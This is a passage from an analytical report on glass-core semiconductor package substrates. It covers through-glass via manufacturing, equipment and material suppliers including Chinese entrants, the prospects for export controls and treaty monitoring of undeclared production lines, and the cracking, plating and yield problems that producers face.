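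Directly drilled holes can be quite straight. *CMUT on Glass Substrate for Next-Generation Medical Imaging and Beyond* (2018), a study of ultrasound sensors, describes laser-drilled holes that narrow from 70 to 50 micrometres through 0.7 mm of glass. The walls lean by about 0.8 degrees, as little as in BOE's best etched hole. The main drawback of drilling is damage. Noack lists small cracks, chips and heat stress as faults of conventional laser processing. He is promoting a rival method, but Park's team also says that drillers must control cracks and debris. A crack too small to notice at this stage can break the core later. Etching avoids much of this damage because the laser only modifies the glass, and the bath then removes the modified part.

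### Getting copper into the holes

Glass does not conduct electricity, so a plating bath cannot deposit copper on it directly. The factory first coats the panel and the walls of the holes with a seed layer, a metal film thin enough to apply without electricity but thick enough to carry the plating current. Copper may not deposit where the seed layer has gaps.

One way to apply the seed is sputtering, in which a machine knocks atoms off a metal plate in a vacuum and they settle on the glass. A typical coating is titanium, which sticks to glass, followed by copper. Display and chip factories use sputtering machines to coat screens and wafers. But the atoms travel in straight lines, and few of them enter a deep hole at an angle that takes them to the middle of the wall. For a straight hole of diameter $D$ through glass of thickness $T$, with atoms arriving from all directions above the panel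 and sticking where they land, geometry gives

$$\frac{\text{seed at mid-depth}}{\text{seed on the face}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{T}\right)^{3}$$

for each face that the machine coats. With 1 micrometre of metal on both faces, a hole with an aspect ratio of 8 gets about 4 nanometres at its middle. At 16 it gets half a nanometre, roughly two atoms, which would not make a continuous film. Walls that lean outwards catch more metal, so an hourglass is easier to coat than a cylinder. Nimbalkar and co-authors accordingly say that tapered or waisted holes suit sputtering, and that large panels and deep holes do not.

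The alternative is electroless plating, a series of chemical baths that deposit copper wherever the liquid reaches. It is cheaper than sputtering and standard in circuit-board factories, but the copper adheres poorly to glass. The baths first attach palladium-tin catalyst particles to the surface, and several of the bonds between glass and copper rely only on electrical attraction between charged layers. Roughening the glass improves adhesion, but Zhang and Liu report that rough walls weaken high-frequency signals. A metal oxide film 20 to 40 nanometres thick between the glass and copper can also improve adhesion. Nimbalkar's group describes a commercial version that survived heat and humidity tests and worked in holes with aspect ratios of up to 5. However, the coating liquid can block the holes.

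Other methods can coat deeper holes. Park and colleagues cite an electroless silver seed layer in holes with an aspect ratio of 9. They also describe atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer at a time from reacting gases. It coats deep walls evenly, but the process is more complicated and expensive. For a core with holes at an aspect ratio of 16, the seed layer looks harder to make than the holes themselves.

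Electroplating then fills the holes with copper. The panel hangs in a solution of copper ions, and a current through the seed layer turns the ions into metal. The current is strongest near the openings, where the liquid also has more copper left in it. If copper grows faster at the opening than inside, it closes the hole and traps a void filled with liquid. Uniform growth can still leave a seam where the copper from opposite walls meets, and repeated heating may later open the seam into a crack.

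Platers use chemical additives to slow copper growth near the openings and speed it up inside. They can also reverse the current at intervals, which dissolves some of the excess copper at the openings but slows the process. A third method relies on the hourglass shape of the holes. In an experiment that Park's group cites, copper first closed the narrow waist, which turned each hole into two shallower ones with a solid floor, and then filled both outwards without voids, with no need for additives. A moderate taper can therefore help with both the seed layer and the filling, even though it looks like an etching fault. Zhang and Liu warn that walls that lean too far can produce X-shaped voids.

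A factory can avoid the filling problem by lining the holes with copper instead. Nimbalkar and colleagues describe an experiment that deposited an even 7.7-micrometre layer of copper on the walls of holes in 500-micrometre-thick glass, though these holes were 220 micrometres wide at the opening, which made them much easier to coat. Polymer can fill the remaining space. In a hole 100 micrometres wide, the same lining would contain about 28% as much copper as a solid copper fill and have about 3.5 times the electrical resistance. A designer could compensate for the higher resistance by adding more holes.

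Lining the holes is also quicker than filling them. At a moderate current density of 1 ampere per square decimetre, copper grows by about 13 micrometres an hour, so the lining would take around 35 minutes, while filling a 100-micrometre hole from its walls would take nearly four hours. Lining also puts less stress on the glass, because copper expands more than glass when heated and a lining contains less copper. An undeclared production line would have good reason to choose lining if it needed working packages more than the lowest resistance.

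### Polishing, build-up and cutting

Plating leaves surplus copper on both faces of the panel. The factory removes it by chemical-mechanical polishing, which presses the panel against a rotating pad with an abrasive liquid. Chip factories polish wafers in the same way, but a machine for round wafers cannot take a panel half a metre wide. Copper is softer than glass, so the pad tends to hollow out the copper in each hole. Park and colleagues warn that this unevenness can spoil the printing of the next layer.

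From here the panel is processed much like a resin one. Workers laminate an insulating film onto each face. A laser opens small holes in the film down to the copper below, and a chemical bath removes the residue. The factory then adds a thin copper seed, covers it with a light-sensitive resist, prints the wiring pattern, plates copper into the gaps, and strips off the resist and the exposed seed. It repeats the cycle for each layer. Ordinary substrate factories use the same laminators, film-drilling lasers, printing machines and plating lines, and circuit-board makers have similar ones.

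The main difference from working with resin panels is handling, since rollers and clamps that suit resin can chip the edge of a glass panel. LPKF's high-volume laser has a table with twelve separately controlled lifting pins to support panels that sag. According to Nimbalkar's group, some researchers laminate a polymer film onto the glass before drilling it to make breakage less likely.

Inspection starts with the bare glass and continues throughout production. A camera can measure the width and roundness of each opening from above. Xing and co-authors break a sample to measure the waist and examine the walls in cross-section, which a factory can do to only a few panels. LPKF (2025) announced that its glass-processing centre in Germany would install an automated optical inspection system from the American firm Onto Innovation. Onto sells the system for advanced substrates and panel packages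 generally, not just for glass.

Once the wiring is complete, the factory tests it electrically and cuts the panel into units with a saw or a laser. This is harder than the glass cutting that display makers do every day, because the panel now has layers of glass, resin and copper, and a rough cut can start cracks at the edge. In pre-dicing, a technique included in Noack's slides, the laser that marks the holes also prepares the cutting lines.

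### How many lasers does a line need?

The laser is the most distinctive machine in the process, so the number that a line needs affects how visible the line is. Suppose holes cover an entire panel at a spacing of 100 micrometres:

$$N = \frac{510}{0.1} \times \frac{515}{0.1} \approx 26.3 \text{ million}$$

Claims about how fast lasers can make holes vary a hundredfold. Noack gives 5,000 holes a second. I-Connect007's *LPKF Exhibits New Laser Solutions for Innovative Interconnects at ECTC* repeats LPKF's claim of more than 5,000 for an earlier machine, in glass up to 500 micrometres thick. With holes 100 micrometres apart, that speed requires moving the panel at half a metre a second and firing one pulse per hole, which seems plausible. For direct drilling with an excimer laser, *Micro-via processing in glass material using long pulse KrF excimer laser* (2025) reports more than 1,000 a second.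 Zhang and Liu cite a laboratory process making about 10,000 a minute, or 167 a second. Glass Worldwide's *Through Glass Via* gives the lowest figure, about 50 a second for a common method that needs several shots per hole, in an item promoting a competing machine.

The table assumes a 30-day month, with lasers that run day and night and no rejected panels.

| Holes per second | Laser time per panel | Lasers for 1,000 panels a month |
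|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 88 minutes | 2 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 hours | 10 |
| 167 | 44 hours | 61 |
| 50 | 6 days | 203 |

At the speed LPKF claims, two lasers would be enough. Breakdowns and rejects would raise the number, perhaps to three or four.

The assumption of 26 million holes is probably much too high, since a core needs closely spaced holes only under the chips, if at all. LPKF's *Vitrion* describes a 510 by 515 mm panel with tens of thousands of holes. At 5,000 holes a second, a panel with 50,000 would need only ten seconds of laser time, but the machine's stage would still have to move the panel back and forth under the beam. If the holes were evenly spread and the panel moved at half a metre a second, that would take about four minutes, so 1,000 panels a month would occupy one laser for less than three days. Even the slowest method in the table would need only one laser for that many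 holes.

The etching bath would not limit output either. One machine etching twelve panels at a time, with six hours in sodium hydroxide per batch, could process up to 1,440 panels a month, ignoring loading and rinsing time. A pilot line could therefore run on one or two fast lasers and a single large bath. Looking for bulk orders of glass-processing equipment would probably not reveal it.

### What would a substrate factory have to add?

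A state with an ordinary package-substrate factory would already have most of the process in place. The table compares the steps for the two kinds of core.

| Step | Resin core | Glass core |
|---|---|---|
| Making holes | Mechanical drill | Ultrafast laser and etching bath, or direct laser drilling |
| Seed layer | Electroless copper | Electroless copper with an adhesion layer, or sputtering |
| Thick copper | Plated lining and a resin plug | Plated lining and a plug, or solid copper |
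| Flattening | Grinding or brushing | Chemical-mechanical polishing |
| Build-up layers | Lamination, laser drilling, printing, plating | The same machines, with gentler handling |
| Inspection | Optical and electrical tests | The same, with added checks of hole shape and cracks |
| Cutting | Saw or router | Saw or laser suited to glass |

Only the laser and the glass-etching bath have no counterpart in a resin line. The seed, polishing and cutting steps need different settings or machines. A display factory would already have glass handling, sputtering and etching, but would have to acquire the copper plating and build-up lines.

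SEMI finds that the industry is fairly confident about supplying the glass and making the holes, but more cautious about plating, build-up, cutting and inspection, where the panel can crack and flaws are hard to see. Substrate factories already own the machines for these more familiar steps, but their engineers would have to relearn how to use them on glass.

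## Who supplies the glass and the equipment?

Few firms sell the glass and the machines that a resin-substrate factory would need to switch to glass cores. TrendForce's *SKC Said to Speed Glass Substrate Mass Production by Year-End* (2026) names eleven leading suppliers, all European, American or Japanese. If no other firms sold these products, the parties to an agreement could track most new glass-core lines by monitoring those eleven companies.

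But TRUMPF (2026), a German maker of lasers and plasma equipment, and E&R Engineering (2026) of Taiwan also advertise equipment for glass panels. TrendForce's *18 Chinese Enterprises Accelerate Positions in Glass Core Substrate Market* (2026) profiles Chinese makers of lasers and etching machines. A dash in the table means TrendForce profiles no Chinese seller for that step, though some may exist.

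| Step | Sellers outside China | Chinese sellers | Could a buyer switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Corning, AGC, SCHOTT, Nippon Electric Glass | – | Yes, after readjusting the laser and bath |
| Laser for the holes | LPKF, TRUMPF, E&R Engineering | Han's Laser, DR Laser, Hymson | Yes |
| Etching bath | Lam Research, YES | Hymson | Yes |
| Seed layer | TRUMPF (generators for coating machines), Japanese firms (adhesion layers) | – | Partly, to ordinary electroless plating |
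| Copper plating | Lam Research | – | Probably, to adapted substrate-plating lines |
| Build-up film | Ajinomoto | – | With difficulty, for glass and resin alike |
| Cutting | DISCO, LPKF, E&R Engineering | – | Yes |
| Inspection | Onto Innovation, KLA | – | Partly, to slower checks on samples |

### Glass and the Corning–BOE memorandum

Corning is American, SCHOTT is German, and AGC and Nippon Electric Glass are Japanese. Corning, AGC and SCHOTT hold most of the supply of blank glass for cores, according to 魏's supply-chain guide *AI封裝關鍵材料玻璃基板怎麼量產？* on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. A buyer can switch glassmakers but has to readjust the laser and the etching bath to the new composition. No industry standard yet makes one firm's panels interchangeable with another's.

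Refusing to sell glass would be a weak control, because a small line uses little of it. 魏 reports an industry rumour that Corning charges about NT$10,000 for a blank panel of the usual size. At that price, a line that processed 1,000 panels a month would spend about NT$120 million (roughly US$4 million) a year on glass. A panel 800 micrometres thick weighs about half a kilogram, so a year's supply would weigh about six tonnes and fit into one shipping container. A state could buy several years' worth before an agreement took effect. The state's main risk would be choosing the wrong glass, since producers have not settled on one type.

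A state might also buy panels with the holes already made. According to the same rumour, the price of a panel rises to about NT$100,000 after the laser and copper-plating steps, which gives glassmakers a reason to do that work themselves. 魏 reports that Corning and AGC want to sell processed cores, and that substrate makers such as Ibiden and Unimicron would rather buy cores than learn to process glass. If such a market develops, a state could own a build-up line without owning a laser or an etching bath. A year's supply of cores would cost around 40 million dollars, and the seller would be the only supplier that knew about the purchase.

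There is little evidence that Chinese firms make glass suitable for packaging. TrendForce describes Chinese firms that thin, drill and plate glass, but none that melts packaging-grade sheet. On 20 May 2026 BOE, China's largest display maker, announced a memorandum of understanding with the US glassmaker Corning, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Narrows Glass Substrate Gap with South Korea* (2026), which cites the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The memorandum reportedly covers glass-core packaging substrates, foldable glass, glass for perovskite solar cells and optical connections. According to TrendForce's August survey, it runs for three years and sets up a joint task force. The survey describes the task force's subject as optical connections, including co-packaged optics, without mentioning glass cores. Co-packaged optics places optical components beside the chips so that data can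 leave the package as light.

BOE's memorandum of understanding with Corning suggests that BOE, which has already built a pilot line for 993 million yuan, still sees something to gain from an American glassmaker. It also shows that Corning is willing to help. It does not show that Corning is supplying glass for BOE's cores, because such memoranda usually commit neither side to buy or sell anything. TechNews' *中國廠商強攻玻璃基板先進封裝，台廠供應鏈整合備戰* (2026) reports that Intel, another American firm, signed a memorandum on through-glass vias with a Hong Kong subsidiary of the Chinese glass processor Lens Technology. These agreements could give Chinese firms know-how that they would keep even if sales were later banned.

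### What has LPKF sold?

LPKF is the firm most closely associated with laser-induced deep etching (LIDE), and its announcements can make glass packaging sound further along than it is. In June 2021 the company reported an order worth 5 to 8 million euros from a leading chipmaker that had installed its first LIDE system early in 2020 (LPKF, 2021). The customer wanted more systems to start volume production of components with glass packages.

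Nearly five years later, most of the business was still in development. In April 2026, LPKF said that numerous chip-industry customers were using LIDE for tests and research, and that it was discussing initial production systems with several of them (LPKF, 2026). Its half-year report in July describes one order from a speciality glassmaker that hoped to qualify as a supplier, and another from Penn State University, which wanted to demonstrate industrial uses of glass substrates (LPKF, 2026).

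In the headline of its next announcement, on 23 September, LPKF (2026) said that a leading Asian packaging manufacturer had selected its equipment for a "production ramp-up". LPKF had received only a letter of intent, for machines worth mid-single-digit millions of euros. The customer already ran one LPKF system, had finished qualifying the process and was preparing its first factory for glass substrates. LPKF did not name the customer or say whether the factory would make cores or interposers.

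LPKF expected the orders "shortly". A week later it lowered its 2026 revenue forecast from 105–120 million euros to 93–100 million, mainly because its solar business was weak. In its results of 29 October, LPKF (2026) still described the deal as a letter of intent and said that customers were moving into production more slowly than expected. It also referred to a follow-up order for production from the first quarter, although its April statement had mentioned only discussions.

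In November, LPKF received a firm order for LIDE systems from another customer, an Asian component maker that will use them to make a different product, glass parts for co-packaged optics. The order is again worth a mid-single-digit number of millions, and LPKF plans to deliver some of the systems before the end of the year and the rest in the first quarter of 2027 (LPKF, 2026). LPKF has not disclosed the customer's production volumes or starting date, according to Evertiq's *LPKF secures new order for LIDE systems in advanced chip packaging* (2026).

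Almost everything public about these sales comes from LPKF. Evertiq's article and dpa-AFX's *LPKF erwartet LIDE-Bestellung von asiatischem Hersteller* (2026) both rely on the company's release, though dpa-AFX adds that investors had been waiting a long time for larger series orders. A listed company has strong legal reasons not to invent orders, so the sales are probably real. "Ramp-up" is a much less specific claim, and the 2021 announcement is a reason for caution. LPKF attributes the delay to the qualification of later production steps, which is a convenient explanation for a laser maker but fits what SEMI found across the industry.

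An undeclared line needs only one or two fast lasers, so orders small enough to disappoint investors could still equip one. Even with 魏's figure of more than three million holes per panel, one LPKF machine could mark 1,000 panels in about three weeks if the holes were evenly spread and the panel moved at half a metre a second. The September letter covers more than one system, so a single system probably costs less than 5 million euros.

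### How far do LPKF's patents reach?

LPKF's patents cover its method of making the holes. LPKF says the process it has patented in Korea gives the holes a distinctive "earthworm" structure, which comes from a chain of tiny blisters that the laser leaves in the glass. That structure might help LPKF tell from the finished glass that someone has used the process without a licence.

The European patent dates from 2022 and has survived a challenge by an anonymous opponent. According to LPKF's *European Patent Office confirms essential LIDE patent* (2025), the office upheld the latest version of the claim that LPKF had submitted, which suggests that LPKF amended the claim during the challenge. The opponent did not appeal by the February 2025 deadline.

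Patents apply country by country, and LPKF has had patent trouble in China before. Silicon Semiconductor's *Court rules in favour of LPKF and against Motorola* reports that a German court ordered Motorola to stop selling phones that infringed an older LPKF patent on a laser process for making antennas. The same patent had lost its validity in China in 2013. LPKF's glass patents could fare better there, since they protect a different invention.

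The patents would hardly matter for an undeclared line, because LPKF can't sue over a factory it doesn't know about, and a state already breaking a treaty is unlikely to worry about infringement. The patents do more to keep rival machines out of European and Korean commercial factories, which may slow the growth of LPKF's competitors.

### The Chinese laser makers

Chinese equipment makers have moved quickly, though most of the evidence comes from the firms themselves or from trade news repeating their statements. Han's Laser had begun delivering Chinese-made equipment for drilling through-glass vias by January 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Glass Substrate* (2026), which relied on the Chinese trade site ICViews.

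DR Laser has worked on laser drilling of glass since 2019 and sells systems for laser-assisted chemical etching, which appears to be its version of LPKF's method. TrendForce reports in its August survey that DR Laser's panel equipment had reached "mass shipments" and that the firm had won export orders and repeat orders from overseas packaging suppliers early in 2026. TrendForce's June article on China and South Korea is more modest, citing DR Laser's own statement, reported by The Beijing News, that it had completed shipments of panel equipment. Neither account names a buyer or gives the number of machines shipped, so "mass shipments" could mean dozens of machines or only a few.

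Hymson makes both the lasers and the etching equipment. According to TrendForce, it has certification from a large, unnamed North American computing company. Hymson's revenue more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to 1.317 billion yuan, but TrendForce attributes the growth to lasers for co-packaged optics. The growth therefore shows that Hymson can build and sell precision lasers in quantity, but it is little evidence of how much equipment Hymson sells for glass cores.

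More detached observers give similar evidence. Chen (2026), in *Chinese equipment makers win early production orders*, reports for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES that Chinese tool makers are moving from prototypes to production orders. LPKF's change of tone is perhaps better evidence, since the company gains nothing by admitting that it has rivals. In March 2025 its chief executive said that there was no comparable process on the market. In April 2026 the company complained of growing competitive pressure from China, though it was describing its business as a whole, and in October it reported intensifying competition in glass packaging without naming a country.

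Someone who works for a partner of a Chinese glass-substrate producer told the Korean newspaper ETNews that China has nearly caught up with South Korea in making and etching the holes. This evidence is weaker, because the speaker has an interest in saying so.

It is unclear how much of a Chinese machine is made in China. The ultrafast laser source inside it could come from abroad, and foreign firms want to supply it. TRUMPF sells such sources, and *Trumpf eyes glass as AI demand drives packaging innovation* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company's representatives promoted them for drilling glass substrates at the China International Optoelectronic Expo in September. If Chinese machine builders depended on imported sources, an export rule on those sources would reach further than one on finished machines. DR Laser and Hymson describe their systems as proprietary or in-house, but that does not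 establish where their laser sources come from.

### From the seed layer to inspection

The later steps probably leave Chinese producers more dependent on foreign suppliers. For the seed layer, TRUMPF sells generators for a kind of sputtering that charges more of the metal atoms, so electric and magnetic fields can steer them into deep holes. TRUMPF calls this the first industrial process of its kind, but no independent test yet supports that claim. The company also warns that a few badly coated holes can make a whole panel unusable. Some producers add a buffer layer between the glass and the copper to absorb stress, and 魏 says this technology is mainly Japanese.

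A state could do without either by using the electroless baths of an ordinary substrate factory, but it would have to accept weaker adhesion or shallower holes, and it would lose more panels.

TrendForce names only one supplier of plating equipment, Lam Research. Plating is less concentrated than this suggests, because every resin-substrate factory already has plating lines that engineers might adapt to glass. The supply of plating chemicals is harder to judge because TrendForce's supplier list omits additives. BOE reportedly fills deep holes without voids, so it has a working chemistry, but it may import the ingredients.

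The usual build-up film is Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), named after the Japanese company that developed it and has long dominated the market. Resin-core substrates for advanced processors use the same film, so a ban on selling it would affect glass and resin lines equally. An order for it would not reveal which kind of line a factory was running.

The Japanese firm DISCO is the established supplier of cutting equipment, but it has at least two competitors. E&R Engineering offers lasers for cutting large glass panels, and LPKF is adding equipment to separate finished packages. A buyer whom DISCO turned away would therefore have other suppliers to approach.

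Inspection tools are harder to replace. TrendForce lists two suppliers, the American firms Onto and KLA. According to 魏, ordinary optical inspection mostly examines the surface and can miss cracks inside the glass and bubbles in the copper. Factories have therefore begun to check panels straight after the laser step, before etching and plating. A factory can run a line without these tools, but it would find many faults only after weeks of work on a panel.

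### How much could the established suppliers control?

The case for a Western and Japanese point of control is strongest for glass, adhesion layers and inspection. It has already become weak for lasers and etching, where a Chinese buyer can choose from at least three domestic firms. Those are the two steps with no counterpart in a resin line, so they are where control would be most useful to an agreement.

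Even the established suppliers' strongest positions may not last. Visionox, another large Chinese display maker, has been assembling its own suppliers of materials and equipment since the second half of 2025, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware's *China moves into semiconductor glass substrates as packaging competition intensifies* reports, citing industry sources, that Chinese firms are setting up whole production flows at once instead of expanding step by step. Firms moving this quickly will probably import whatever they cannot yet buy in China, so the established suppliers could keep getting Chinese orders for several more years even as domestic rivals improve.

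TrendForce cautions that display equipment does not suit chip packaging and that newcomers have to buy new semiconductor-grade tools. Converting a screen factory would therefore require more purchases than the similarity of the processes suggests, and the sellers would have records of them.

There is also little sign that the established firms act as gatekeepers now. Corning is cooperating with BOE, and TRUMPF is seeking customers in China. LPKF had an operating loss of 12.8 million euros in the first nine months of 2026 and is considering raising new capital. These finances give it a strong reason to accept orders and make it a weak basis for a treaty. These suppliers could become a point of control only if their governments imposed common rules on sales before buyers stocked up on glass and spare machines.

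### A state without display or laser industries

A state without China's industries would have to import nearly everything, starting with the lasers. If it had no ordinary substrate factory, it would also have to buy the build-up machines. It would probably need the sellers' engineers to install the equipment and keep it running. More people and companies would therefore know about the line.

Such a state would still have a growing choice of sellers. *Glass substrates, TGV set to reshape 2027 advanced packaging race* (Han, 2026) reports that supply chains in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China now compete in glass, drilling, metallization and build-up. TrendForce (2026) describes a growing group of equipment and material suppliers in Taiwan alone. Some of the new sellers come from well outside the chip industry. *FSC teams with South Korean maker on TGV equipment for glass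 substrates* (Liao, 2026) reports that Fu Chun Shin, a Taiwanese maker of plastic-moulding machines, agreed in September 2026 to work with a Korean-Chinese joint venture on equipment for through-glass vias. The two will first approach large circuit-board, substrate and chip-assembly companies in Taiwan and Southeast Asia.

If only Western and Japanese governments restricted sales, the state could buy its hole-making equipment from DR Laser or the Korean-Chinese venture. Export rules would work much better against the state than against China, provided that China, South Korea and Taiwan also applied them. The state's easiest way around such rules might be to buy finished cores instead of processing the glass itself.

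## How do glass cores fail, and how close are producers to volume production?

Most failures in a glass core happen because glass cracks without bending first and because the copper in its holes expands several times as much as the glass when heated. Some flaws break a panel within minutes. Others, called latent defects, pass the substrate tests and cause a failure only after the factory has attached the chips or the customer has started using the package.

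| Failure | Usual cause | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage in handling | Clamps, rollers or sagging panels | At once |
| Cracks around holes | Laser damage, later widened by hot copper | At inspection, or much later under heat |
| Splitting from a cut edge (SeWaRe) | Chips left by the saw, pulled open by the build-up layers | After cutting, during soldering or in service |
| Voids in the copper | Holes that close before their middles fill | In X-ray images or cross-sections, or during soldering |
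| Copper peeling off the glass | Weak adhesion and unequal shrinking | After repeated heating and cooling |
| Copper pushed out of the holes | Copper expanding more than the glass | During curing or soldering |

### Broken panels and cracked holes

Breakage is the simplest failure and costs the least per panel, because the producer notices it before doing more work on the panel. It can still use up a lot of glass. Tom's Hardware, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Absolics, the American subsidiary of the Korean materials group SKC, broke hundreds of panels every couple of days in early tests. Even 200 panels every two days would come to 3,000 a month, three times the throughput of the 1,000-panel line considered earlier. Early tests are a poor guide to what Absolics breaks now, but a newcomer could waste a similar amount while learning to handle the material.

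Cracks from hole-making are more troublesome because they can be too small to see. In The Korea Herald's *Samsung, LG and SK see glass substrates as next upgrade* (2026), a microscopic crack from an early step can split the part later, during testing or packaging. Whether it does so depends on the depth of the crack and the tension across it. For a crack at the edge of a sheet, the critical depth is

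$$a_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{K}{1.12\,\sigma}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the tension and $K$ is the toughness of the glass, about 0.75 MPa·√m for common types. A deeper crack runs through the glass at once. A shallower one can still grow slowly in moist air, because water attacks the strained bonds at its tip. This is how a crack that was harmless on the day of the test can become a failure months later.

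Wang (2026), in *LG Innotek tackles glass substrate microcrack issue as 2028 production race*, calls microcracks one of the toughest yield challenges for glass substrates. LG Innotek, a Korean electronic components maker, is applying its own AI to the problem.

### Splitting from a cut edge

The saw or laser that cuts a finished panel into substrates leaves small chips in the edge of the glass. The resin and copper build-up layers then pull on that edge, because they shrank more than the glass when the panel cooled after curing. This pull would curl the upper half of the core upwards and the lower half downwards if the halves were free. A chip can therefore grow into a crack that runs inwards between the two faces and splits the core into two thinner sheets.

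Engineers call this failure SeWaRe. TrendForce uses the name more broadly, for micro-cracks from drilling as well as cutting, and calls them the biggest challenge for mass production. The pull on the edge grows with the total thickness of the build-up layers, so a large AI package with ten or more layers on each side is more likely to split than a simple communications part.

Tom's Hardware reports that edge coatings have cut the measured stress from 95 to 49 megapascals (MPa), though it names neither the researchers nor the sample. If the figures are right, the formula above implies that the coating nearly quadruples the depth at which a crack would run, from about 16 micrometres to about 60. Saw chips 30 micrometres deep would then ruin an uncoated edge but might be acceptable on a coated one.

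The coating should slow the growth of small cracks even more. The time that a crack takes to reach its critical depth varies roughly as

$$t \propto \sigma^{-n}$$

with $n$ around 16 for ordinary window glass. For the same starting crack and a steady stress, going from 95 to 49 MPa would lengthen that time some 40,000 times. Core glasses have different exponents and real packages heat and cool, so the number is only an indication. It does explain why producers put so much work into edges.

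Shinko Electric, a Japanese substrate maker, uses a resin edge to reduce cracking and peeling. In July 2026 it showed a substrate with 11 copper layers on each side of the glass, according to 李 in *三星电机玻璃基板量产时间表三度推迟，最早2028年才能投产*. Another remedy is to use insulating films that cure below 180 °C, so that the panel cools through a smaller temperature range.

### What heat does to copper in a hole

Take a core 500 micrometres thick and heat it by 200 degrees, roughly the rise from a plating bath to the peak of soldering. Copper expands by about 17 parts per million per degree and a typical low-expansion glass by about 3.5. If neither held the other back, the copper would lengthen by 1.70 micrometres and the glass by 0.35:

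$$(17 - 3.5)\times 10^{-6} \times 500\ \mu\text{m} \times 200 = 1.35\ \mu\text{m}$$

In an 800-micrometre core the difference would be 2.16 micrometres.

But the copper sticks to the wall of the hole, so the glass does hold it back. The copper ends up shorter than it would be if free, which means that it is under compression, and it pushes on the glass in return. If the glass did not give at all, the stress in the copper would be its stiffness $E$ multiplied by the expansion that the glass prevents:

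$$\sigma = E\,\Delta\alpha\,\Delta T \approx 120\ \text{GPa} \times 0.0027 \approx 320\ \text{MPa}$$

Plated copper often deforms permanently at a lower stress than this. Real glass gives a little, so the true stress is lower, but copper near the openings can still flow outwards and stay there after the package cools. The bump may be a micrometre high or less, but that can be enough to lift the insulating film or damage the fine wiring above.

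The copper also pushes sideways. For a filled hole in a thin sheet, the pressure on the wall is

$$p = \frac{\Delta\alpha\,\Delta T}{\dfrac{1-\nu_c}{E_c}+\dfrac{1+\nu_g}{E_g}}$$

where $E$ is the stiffness and $\nu$ is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched. The subscripts stand for copper and glass. Typical values give about 120 MPa, and the glass at the wall is under an equal tension around the hole. A flaw only 10 micrometres deep could then spread. Cracks between closely spaced holes are a particular risk because the stressed regions overlap.

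Cooling reverses the forces, because the copper shrinks more than the glass and pulls away from the wall of its hole. The pull is strongest if the copper deformed while hot, because it no longer fits the hole. If adhesion is weak, the copper peels off the wall. Each further cycle of heating and cooling stresses the same boundary again.

A producer could choose a glass that expands more. At Noack's figure of 7 parts per million, the mismatch with copper falls by about a quarter, but the mismatch with silicon grows.

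### Trapped liquid

A void in the copper raises the electrical resistance of the hole and leaves a weak spot where a crack can start. A void that traps plating liquid, which is mostly water, is worse. At 250 °C, near the peak soldering temperature, the trapped water reaches about 40 atmospheres. A void that caused no trouble in an electrical test at room temperature can therefore burst when the factory attaches the chips.

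Producers can fill the holes with copper without leaving voids, at least in samples. TPK, a Taiwanese maker of touch panels, announced solid copper fillings in October 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *宸鴻：先進封裝TGV擬2028年量產 TPCA先亮相* (2026). It tested them in a daisy chain, a row of holes wired one after another so that a single break stops the current. This test shows that the filled holes conduct when new, but not how they will behave after a thousand cycles of heating and cooling.

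### What have reliability tests found?

Chipmakers test packages by ageing them quickly. In thermal cycling, a chamber cools them well below freezing and heats them to around 125 °C, often 1,000 times. Humidity tests commonly hold them at 85 °C and 85% relative humidity for 1,000 hours, which speeds up corrosion and the slow growth of cracks. Drop tests matter more for phones than for data-centre accelerators.

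The number of samples matters as much as the number of cycles. If a share $f$ of packages would fail the test, the chance that $N$ samples all pass is $(1-f)^N$, which is about 10% when $f$ is 1% and $N$ is 230. So 230 passes with no failures would give 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of packages would fail the test. One successful demonstration package gives almost no information about the failure rate.

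Producers have mostly published demonstrations, without the sample sizes, test cycles and failures that an outsider would need to judge them. Tom's Hardware says testers reported no micro-cracking in Intel's bridge-in-glass sample of January 2026, but gives no details of the test. TechNews reports that in June TSMC disclosed results from verifying glass-substrate packaging with Taiwanese and Japanese suppliers, and presents them as a breakthrough for large AI chips. Nimbalkar and colleagues reported that adhesion films between copper and glass passed heat and humidity tests, but testing one boundary doesn't show how a finished package would hold up.

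Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Samsung's components company, submitted a prototype to a global maker of communications chips, but it failed the reliability test, and the company has to develop and submit a new version. This is the clearest reported result from a customer, and 李 relays it from the Korean trade outlet The Elec, which cited an unnamed source. The account does not identify the test or the kind of failure, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was a crack, peeling at a hole or something easier to fix. A prototype for an AI accelerator would probably face a harder test, because its package is larger and has more layers.

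Newspim's *큐알티, 글로벌 고객사 유리기판 신뢰성 평가·불량 분석 수행* describes how QRT, a Korean firm that examines glass substrates for chip companies, looks for poorly filled holes, tiny cracks, and cracking or peeling where copper and glass expand unequally. To inspect a chosen hole, its engineers cut through it with an ion beam, which destroys the sample, and examine the cross-section under an electron microscope. Criteria for judging glass substrates are not yet settled, and customers ask for different tests even on the same substrate.

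QRT's early orders were mostly single investigations of failed prototypes. Some customers now return for testing after each change to their process. This is modest evidence of progress, since a firm that keeps retesting the same product has presumably already made it work once. However, QRT profits from the testing and does not publish its revenue from glass.

### Is there a reliable yield figure?

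An unverified yield figure of 60 to 70% for glass substrates circulates online without a source. Even if it were true, it would be of little use without knowing the producer and the production step, because a factory with an excellent yield in hole-making can still have a terrible yield after cutting.

Small losses also build up over a long process. If each of the roughly 190 steps Cha counted spoiled one panel in a thousand, 83% of panels would survive, but only 39% would if each step spoiled five in a thousand. A final yield of 60 to 70% would need an average yield of 99.7 to 99.8% per step.

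Producers must also form nearly every hole without a defect, because each package contains so many. A panel has room for 36 packages of the size that Intel showed in January. A panel with 50,000 holes would have about 1,400 per package, and one with the three million that 魏 reports would have about 83,000. If one bad hole ruins a package and the producer wants 90% of packages to have none, it can accept one bad hole in about 13,000 in the first case and one in about 790,000 in the second. The ion-trap wafer, in which all 19,360 holes opened, is too small a sample to confirm even the first of these rates with much confidence. Designers can relax the requirement somewhat by providing spare holes for power, but spares help less against a crack that crosses several holes at once.

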